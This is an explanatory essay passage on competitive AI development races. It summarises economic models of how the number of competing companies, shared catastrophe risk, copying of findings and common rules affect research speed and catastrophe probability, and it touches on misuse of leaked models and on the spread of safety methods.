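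Both models assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous, partly because each side could rely on the other to be careful. Copying makes it more likely that a loser can also cause a disaster, because it gives more competitors a technology powerful enough to do harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore add a second source of danger.

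### Companies that share one catastrophe

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies commercial developers and is more favourable to sharing. It covers the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning, and a full year multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

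With three companies, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of a company's expected payoff: 0.25 because it values earlier rewards more, and 2.5 because it is more likely to win. The company also counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, since the other two bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if this reduces the total danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points of cumulative hazard. If a rule delayed all three companies, their odds of winning would not change and together they would bear all the danger, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

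| Case | Danger a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

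Companies race harder when there are more of them, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from which it could take the prize. This matters for Hanson's argument because adding competitors is one way to shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up.

Sharing has the opposite effect if it is complete and immediate. Suppose every company publishes each finding about capabilities as soon as it is made, so that they all work from the same frontier. No company can then get ahead, so research no longer improves a company's odds of winning. It also advances every company's models, which adds to the danger at all of them. Each company then weighs the whole danger against the value of arriving earlier, and in the model they slow to the pace of the common rule. Economists worry about this effect in ordinary industries, where firms do less research because they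 can't keep the results to themselves, but here it prevents most of the catastrophes.

Real leaks are slower and less complete. Gan notes that if findings come out late, their discoverer keeps a head start until then, which restores part of the contest. Partial copying might still help by making a head start less valuable. When Gan halved the effect of a head start on the odds, the chance of catastrophe with three companies fell from 75 to 49 per cent. But copying can also bring more companies to the frontier, which makes each of them race harder.

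Slowing down helps in the model only because safety knowledge builds up over time. If it did not, delay would prolong the danger, and companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The result also depends on companies caring only about their value at the end of the period. A developer that needs better models next year to pay for its computers would have another reason to hurry, even if it shared everything. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings without slowing down.

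The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the value of a head start so that three companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead, the common rule still reduces it, to about 4 per cent. The result for the number of companies is less certain, because it assumes that adding a company does not raise the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new company adds its own danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, though the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

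A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut the share of their computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model the companies still have the same incentive to race.

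### Openness, misuse and time for safety

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve AI. In the long term, he thought openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolised the technology, but would also leave the leaders with less time to work on safety.

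A developer that is six months ahead can spend four months testing a dangerous model and still finish first. If copying has reduced its lead to two months, the same tests would put it two months behind. But a longer lead only helps in this way if the developer uses the time for safety, and a developer that expects a great prize might use it to get further ahead instead. The argument for a lopsided race is therefore strongest when the leader is known to be careful, and Hanson's argument is strongest when nobody can tell whether the leader is careful.

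Leaks can also spread a dangerous ability to people who will misuse it. A company that runs its own model can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computer, and a model that a rival has distilled from its outputs may have the skills without the safeguards. If each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance a year of allowing a serious attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 per cent with one owner and 63 per cent with 100. But wider access also helps people find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would use, which these figures leave out. The overall risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model.

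Safety methods leak as well, and developers have less reason to hide them because a rival's accident could harm everyone. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, and leading developers later used versions of it to make language models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The method spread partly because it also made the models more useful. A precaution that takes time or money without making the models more useful will probably spread more slowly, since knowing about it doesn't give a hurried competitor a reason to adopt it.

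Developers may also respond to better safety methods by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept the same pace. Because they race harder, the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Most of the benefit remains, which supports Bostrom's view that developers should be more willing to share safety methods than methods for making AI more capable.

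Abiri uses the speed of copying to argue against weakening safety rules. If a lead disappears within months, a country that gives up oversight to move faster takes on a lasting danger for a brief advantage. This argument is strong if a lead of a few months can't decide the outcome, but weaker if AI speeds up its own development so much that a few months are enough to dominate. Governments that believe a few months are enough will still want to race.

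Rivals who want to slow down together need to know how advanced the others are. Gan cites a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Companies can reveal their positions without giving away their methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely did when they published their loss curves. Such disclosures do little to help a follower catch up. They could alarm rivals who learn they are level, but could also make an agreement between them easier to check.
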